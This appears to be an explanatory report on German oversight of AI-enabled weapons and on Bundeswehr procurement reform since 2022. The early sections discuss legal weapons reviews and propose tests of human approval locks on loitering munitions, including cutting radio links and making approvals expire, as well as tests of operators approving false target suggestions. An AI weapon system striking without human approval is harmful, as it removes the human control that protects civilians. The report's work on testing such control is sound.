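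Germany must also review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can largely answer this for a rifle from its design, but for a weapon that recognises targets, the answer depends on how often it is wrong and under what conditions. The lawyers therefore need the testers' figures, and may need new ones after an update. It is less clear whether the article covers a program like Clarity as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare", although the program's recommendations may shape hundreds of attacks.

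The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on which company sells it, so the Act could apply to a version of Clarity that Helsing sold to a police force.

The Bundeswehr (2026) sums up its AI strategy as people continuing to make the important decisions, with AI systems supporting them. It has also revised its AI concept, a document that Locker and Brink told Vetter had taken years to appear.

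### Can anyone test for human control?

The phrase "important decisions" is too vague to give a test engineer much guidance. Approving a strike is clearly an important decision. But if software has found 40 vehicles and shows the operator only the three it ranks as most dangerous, that selection may matter as much as the approval, because the operator cannot correct an omission without knowing about it.

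The BAAINBw is more precise when it publicly describes loitering munitions as attacking only after the operator has decided. That condition could go straight into the catalogue of requirements that the army countersigns, and from there into the contract. The contracts for the HX-2 and Virtus are at least partly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The public has only a policy on human control and a description of how the weapons work, and neither defines what would count as a failure in testing.

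It would not be difficult to design a test in which a munition flies towards a valid target, and the testers withhold approval, cut the radio link and see whether it attacks. They could also make approvals expire after a set time, so that a drone that has lost contact does not strike a place where the situation has changed. Unlike target recognition, this lock can be ordinary program code with a limited number of states, so engineers can inspect it line by line and do not need hundreds of flights to show that it works.

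Testing whether operators would reject a wrong target is much harder. One way would be to mix ambulances and burnt-out wrecks into the software's target suggestions during an exercise, at the pace operators would face in combat, and count how many they approve. If they approved 90 out of 100 false suggestions, the weapon would still meet the literal requirement for a human decision, because a person had decided each time. A useful contract would therefore limit the combined error rate of the operator and the software. The BAAINBw could measure this in the user trials it has to hold anyway, though a poor result might be due to the training or the screen rather than the drone.

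### How much more to automate

One military argument for more automation is that a small force watching a long border cannot assign a person to every sensor. Panzerbrigade 45 is to have about 5,000 soldiers, of whom some 1,800 were in Lithuania in November 2026, and NATO officials warn that Russia could be able to mount a large-scale attack on allied territory as early as 2029. Another argument is that jamming can cut drones off from their operators, as it did in Ukraine. In June Freuding said that the army wanted to expand its use of drones and autonomous weapons rapidly, according to *German army to expand drone deployment* (2026).

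*Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, a paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, describes considerable gaps in what the Bundeswehr can do on the digital battlefield. It calls for clear responsibilities and a basic trust in the Bundeswehr's own AI, so that neither decisions nor innovation become paralysed. Clear responsibilities would help under any policy. Trust is more doubtful as a starting point, because too much of it can lead a tired officer to approve a bad suggestion. It would be better to build trust gradually, based on test results.

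Leon Oelschläger argues in Blätter's *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026) that armies are handing targeting decisions to technology while hardly anyone debates the ethical and legal questions. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin*, the researcher Jutta Weber thinks warfare with autonomous weapons can hardly be ethical and wants clear limits on their use.

International rules are unlikely to set such limits soon. In early September 2026 the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons. Fersen (2026) writes in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the last night. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, complained that changes in the final hours had weakened both the definition of an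 autonomous weapon and the protection of civilians.

Fersen accuses Germany of keeping its options open and demands that the military "chain of force" remain exclusively in human hands. Taken literally, this would rule out not only drones that choose their own victims but also Uranos KI, Clarity and an interceptor that has 18 seconds to react, since all three are parts of such a chain. A narrower rule would forbid weapons to attack people or crewed vehicles unless a person has approved that particular target. It would still allow these three systems, and the BAAINBw could test whether a weapon complies. But it would not stop an officer from approving all the system's suggestions without question, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument.

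## What has procurement reform since 2022 changed, and what do critics say?

Since 2022 Germany has passed two laws to speed up purchases for the Bundeswehr, and the Defence Ministry has reorganised itself and then the BAAINBw. The reforms began under Christine Lambrecht, who was defence minister when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2022 the ministry reviewed its procurement, and parliament passed the first of the two laws, the acceleration act (Bundeswehrbeschaffungsbeschleunigungsgesetz, BwBBG). The act relaxed the rules for buying military equipment and directly related work, and was due to expire at the end of 2026.

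After becoming defence minister in January 2023, Boris Pistorius began by appointing Lehnigk-Emden president of the BAAINBw, telling officials to prioritise speed, and suspending internal rules that went further than the law required. He then dissolved three of the ministry's subdivisions, moved more than 200 posts out of it and restructured over 1,000 others, more than a third of the total. The BMVg called this its largest structural change since 2012. Another reorganisation in August 2025 was meant to bring armaments, innovation and cyber closer together, according to DSEI Gateway News' *Bundeswehr restructures in bid to speed up procurements* (2025).

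### What the 2026 act allows

The 2026 acceleration act (BwPBBG) replaced the 2022 act on 14 February 2026 and applies until the end of 2035. The main part of this package has the same German name and abbreviation as the old act, and another part makes it easier to build military airfields. In the Bundestag's economic committee, the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the far-right AfD voted for the bill, while the Greens and the Left voted against it (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie*, 2026).

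The *Gesetz zur beschleunigten Planung und Beschaffung für die Bundeswehr* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, covers everything the Bundeswehr needs, from drones to office furniture, once a contract reaches the value at which EU procurement law applies. Officials therefore no longer have to work out whether a purchase is military enough to qualify. But bidders lose protection even on purchases that are not urgent.

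The BAAINBw may now open a tender before it has secured the money, as long as it tells the bidders. Companies can then write their offers during the budget negotiations, which could save months. But the office can cancel the tender if the funding falls through for reasons that are not its fault. The bidders have then worked for nothing, which a large arms company can afford more easily than a start-up.

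The office also has more freedom to pay in advance if its market survey suggests that this would attract more bidders, improve quality or help arms production expand faster. This could help start-ups buy components without first finding an investor, but the state may lose its money if the company fails. The act's section on budget law makes no other change, so it kept the rule that the budget committee must approve contracts above 25 million euros.

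German authorities normally have to divide large contracts into lots so that smaller companies can bid for a part. The act removes this duty for the Bundeswehr. The BAAINBw can still split a drone contract, but it no longer has to justify keeping it whole. A single contract is quicker to award than several, and it makes one supplier responsible for making the parts work together. But small specialists may have to become subcontractors, on whatever terms the main contractor offers. Single contracts also fit poorly with the MOSABw's modular approach.

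The act also makes it easier to exclude companies from outside the EU. The BAAINBw can do this at any point in an award procedure, and an excluded company can't ask the procurement tribunal to review the decision. The BAAINBw can also require a minimum share of European goods or rule out subcontractors from elsewhere. Norwegian companies count as European, and so do those from countries whose procurement agreement with the EU covers the contract, though such agreements generally leave out weapons.

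Excluding suppliers from outside the EU reduces the number of offers to evaluate and of possible complaints, and it may make Germany less dependent on foreign suppliers. It also reduces choice, since the office could exclude a Ukrainian drone maker, for example, even if its product had already worked under jamming at the front. Officials can negotiate with one company alone if no other can supply what they need, and they may ignore rivals outside the EU when deciding whether this is the case. For weapons purchases, they have to consider the effect on European technological sovereignty but don't have to record how they did so, which would make it hard for an auditor to check their reasoning later.

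The biggest shortcut is to hold no EU tender. The EU treaties allow this where a country's essential security interests are at stake. Under the 2026 act, purchases for European or NATO defence readiness generally affect those interests. Parliament added that contracts for key defence technologies, or for Germany's technological sovereignty, may also affect them. Software for autonomous combat aircraft fits that description well, and the ministry planned to use a national-security exemption for its CFSN contract with Helsing. An exemption can avoid the need for a competition, but it leaves the BAAINBw without a rival offer to compare prices. But a national law can't widen an exemption in the EU treaties, and the European Court of Justice has interpreted this one narrowly.

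For products that don't exist yet, the BAAINBw can hold a competition for concepts or form an "innovation partnership", which combines development and purchase in one procedure. The partnership avoids a second tender after development, but a company that has a better idea partway through may be unable to compete. The BAAINBw should also consider specifying what a product must do rather than how to build it. Contracts that include IT should provide for reasonable updates and upgrades. For a drone, this could spare the office from negotiating over every new recognition model.

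The government estimated that its draft of the act would save the federal administration at least 178,000 euros a year. It expected to save about 22.7 million euros through a parallel change in administrative rules, which would raise the value limits for smaller Bundeswehr contracts. These estimates suggest that simpler rules for small purchases would reduce officials' work far more than the act itself, but they don't measure how long soldiers wait for equipment.

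### What losing bidders can still do

A company that thinks it has lost unfairly first complains to the federal procurement tribunal and can then appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf. An appeal used to stop the office from signing the contract for a time, and the court could extend the stop until it ruled. Under the 2026 act, the office can sign as soon as the tribunal rejects the complaint.

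The first major dispute over this rule was about parcel lockers from which Bundeswehr soldiers could collect clothing and equipment. A losing bidder challenged the award. According to a law firm's analysis, Noerr's *Dusseldorf Higher Regional Court refers Armed Forces Planning and Procurement Acceleration Act* (2026), the tribunal rejected the complaint on 21 January 2026, and the company appealed on 30 January. The act took effect on 14 February and also applied to procedures already under way. Three days later, the contracting authority signed the contract with the winning bidder.

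The court considers the rule unconstitutional. Leinemann Partner (2026), another law firm, reports that the court referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court on 18 May, objecting that the rule undermines bidders' ability to win the contract itself. The members of the procurement tribunal are officials, not judges, so a company may not get a hearing before a judge until the contract has gone to someone else and it can only claim damages. Noerr points out that damages are hard to prove and can't replace the experience of carrying out the contract, which a young company needs to win the next one.

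The delay that the rule removes is also rare. Of just under 24,000 German award procedures above the EU thresholds in 2024, about 100 led to such an appeal, and the courts extended the stop in only 38. Bundeswehr contracts were a fraction of these. An authority in a hurry could already ask for permission to sign early. Law firms have a financial interest in these disputes continuing, but the figures are a strong argument against the rule. The best reply is that an average is of little use in judging a single large weapons contract, where one appeal could delay a whole brigade's equipment.

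The government argues that complicated procedures must not hold up the Bundeswehr's growth while Russia threatens Europe. A 2006 Constitutional Court decision gives this argument some support, because it let the legislature put speed before a losing bidder's interests. But the decision concerned contracts below the EU thresholds, which are so numerous that the judges called them a mass phenomenon. GvW (2026), a third law firm, describes a wider debate about the strain that faster rearmament puts on competition.

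If the Constitutional Court strikes down the rule, contracts signed during an appeal may be invalid, and the authority might have to resume the tender. In the meantime, a careful official may therefore prefer to wait for the outcome of an appeal anyway.

The act also protects some contracts that the office awarded unlawfully, for instance without a legally required tender. The tribunal can leave such a contract in force if compelling public interests justify it, but must then shorten the contract or fine the contracting authority up to 10 per cent of the contract's value. This avoids taking equipment away from soldiers because of an official's mistake, but the company that should have been able to bid still has no contract.

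### Five areas and three routes

The armaments reform agenda (Reformagenda Rüstung) deals with the BAAINBw itself. In November 2025, Pistorius commissioned it from Jens Plötner, a state secretary in the ministry, who drew on outside experts and BAAINBw staff, according to Behörden Spiegel (2026). Pistorius presented the result to the Bundestag's defence committee on 20 May 2026.

Großwald's *BAAINBw "Reformagenda Rüstung"* describes a matrix of five capability areas (land, sea, air, space, and cyber and information) and three routes. "Fast track" is for urgent or fairly simple purchases, "innovation" for forward-looking technologies, and "complex" for large projects. According to the ministry's statement, which Spartanat republished in English, planners assign each case to a route before it becomes a procurement project. A team buying a simple radio should then not have to follow the same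 steps as a team buying a frigate.

An AI-enabled drone could fit any of the three routes. The urgency of the HX-2 and Virtus orders suggests the fast track, but innovation is the better choice because neither drone was fully developed when the ministry ordered it. A repeat order for a drone that had passed its qualification could take the fast track. An uncrewed combat aircraft that has to work with fighters and satellites belongs under "complex". However, planners must choose a route early, when they know least about whether the software works. A sensible system would let a project change routes after a bad test without starting over.

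The office's central market observation should help with this choice. But in a matrix structure, aircraft specialists and the managers of the innovation route may disagree about the same drone. Unless the ministry makes clear who settles such disagreements, the new structure could add another approval step.

The changes began in the summer of 2026. CORRECTIV's *Bis Ende 2027* reports that they should be complete by the end of 2027, when Panzerbrigade 45 is also supposed to be fully operational. The office will therefore have to equip the brigade while reorganising itself.

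### What Koblenz was promised

Before the details were public, people in Koblenz had reason to worry that jobs might move elsewhere. On 23 February 2026 Pistorius visited the office, praised Lehnigk-Emden and confirmed that the headquarters would stay, though new sites would be added. Table.Media's headline, *BAAINBw: Pistorius appeases Koblenz* (2026), presented the visit as an effort to calm local concerns. The agenda in May repeated the promise and ruled out job cuts.

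Dresden is to get a larger site for IT and cyber, Kiel an innovation centre, and Bremen a new office for space and maritime projects. The BAAINBw will also open its first office in Brussels to keep in touch with the EU and NATO. The new sites may make it easier to hire specialists who would not move to the Rhine, and officials in Kiel or Bremen would be closer to shipbuilders and space companies.

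The promise protects only the jobs Koblenz has now. The BAAINBw is growing, and the ministry could put most of the additional posts elsewhere without breaking the promise, which would shrink the city's share of the office.

In May, Table.Media reported that the arms industry mainly wanted the BAAINBw to communicate better. More sites could help if each company had one person to call. They could also make communication harder, because a company selling a drone with new software for use at sea might have to deal with Kiel, Dresden and Bremen as well as Koblenz.

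### Where the time goes

Critics disagree about what slows procurement down. The figures on appeals suggest that lawsuits are a small part of the problem. The other legal changes may save more time, especially where they let the office skip a tender or start it early, but they affect only the stage between approval of the need and the contract.

Xpert.Digital, a company blog, blames the office and suggests that its structure may prevent it from turning money into equipment efficiently. The Federal Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending, said in a special report in May 2025 that the Bundeswehr as a whole was top-heavy and should move people from administration to the troops. The BAAINBw has added civilian staff since then. The increase in purchases may justify more staff, but if each purchase still requires the same number of signatures, some of the new staff will spend their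 time on approvals.

Changing staff habits is harder than changing the structure of an organisation. In the foreword to the defence ministry's (BMVg) agenda against bureaucracy, Pistorius hopes that less paperwork will make staff more willing to take decisions. But an official who signs quickly and makes a mistake may face an inquiry, while one who asks for another opinion rarely does. If Pistorius wants staff to decide quickly, he will have to defend some officials whose quick decisions turn out badly.

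The bribery case in Koblenz shows that he can't defend every shortcut. Rhein-Zeitung's *Strenge Sicherheitsregeln* (2026) links the discovery of the alleged deal to the office's strict security rules. One discovered case doesn't show how many others the rules miss, but the office has to rely more on its own checks because the 2026 act weakens those that competitors provide.

Some of the delay starts with the army, for example when it asks for changes to a product that other forces already use. The 2026 act directs buyers to look first at what is on the market, including civilian markets, but service chiefs may still want something better. The ministry's rule that changes to existing products must be indispensable is more useful, provided the ministry is willing to reject requests that don't meet it.

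Parliament's role in procurement has also drawn criticism. In September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the defence committee, proposed abolishing the 25-million-euro submissions and involving parliament earlier instead, according to *Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026). Members could then influence what the Bundeswehr buys before officials have spent a year negotiating, but they would lose the chance to stop a contract once they know the price and the supplier. In February the budget committee used its review at that later stage to cap the drone contracts.

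The committee itself seems to work quickly. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* reports that it approved 16 items worth over 9.5 billion euros in one sitting on 8 July 2026. But this was the last sitting before the summer break, and a contract ready a week later would have had to wait until members returned. More frequent sittings, or a written procedure during the recess, would avoid this delay and keep parliament's veto.

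Finally, the factories may be too slow even if the law shortens tenders, because they also need trained welders and explosives. In *BAAINBw auf Marktsuche*, Ehlke notes that much arms production still resembles craft work, and that the new market observation gives more weight to whether a company can produce in large numbers. *Lehren aus der Zeitenwende* (2026), by Glas, Hendrik Bangert and Michael Eßig, all of the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, argues that the effect of the extra money depends on how strategically the Bundeswehr buys. It recommends that the Bundeswehr plan ahead of the market, make it easier for new suppliers to enter and strengthen competition. Several of the act's shortcuts work against these aims, since a direct award today may leave the office with fewer bidders next time.

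### Money committed and equipment received

Funding has grown. Xpert.Digital puts defence spending for 2026 at 108.2 billion euros, including 47.88 billion for military procurement. That is about 44 per cent, close to the share of around 45 per cent that Glas and his colleagues cite from a study by the Kiel Institute, an economic research centre.

In 2025 the ministry submitted 103 contracts above the 25-million-euro threshold to parliament, up from 97 the year before. They were worth more than 83.5 billion euros in total, or about 810 million each on average. The total is about one and three-quarter times the 2026 procurement budget because many of the contracts will run for years. A large part of the money is therefore still unpaid and is for equipment that companies have not yet built.

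In its review of the current government's first year, the BMVg concluded that procurement had become much faster and that urgently needed equipment was reaching the troops. The number of submissions is weak evidence for this. It rose by only 6 per cent, while the total number of BAAINBw contracts fell slightly, and neither figure measures how long a purchase takes. A better test would compare similar purchases before and after each reform, measuring the time from approved need to signed contract and from contract to usable weapon. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the laws from that of the money, since a buyer with a full budget can also avoid much of the negotiation over priorities.

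Even a small, urgently needed weapon such as an attack drone can arrive long after its purchase is approved. More than nine months after the budget committee approved the first orders, the BAAINBw was still qualifying the HX-2 and Virtus drones and waiting for the first deliveries. Most of that time went on finishing and testing the drones, work that no procurement law can replace.
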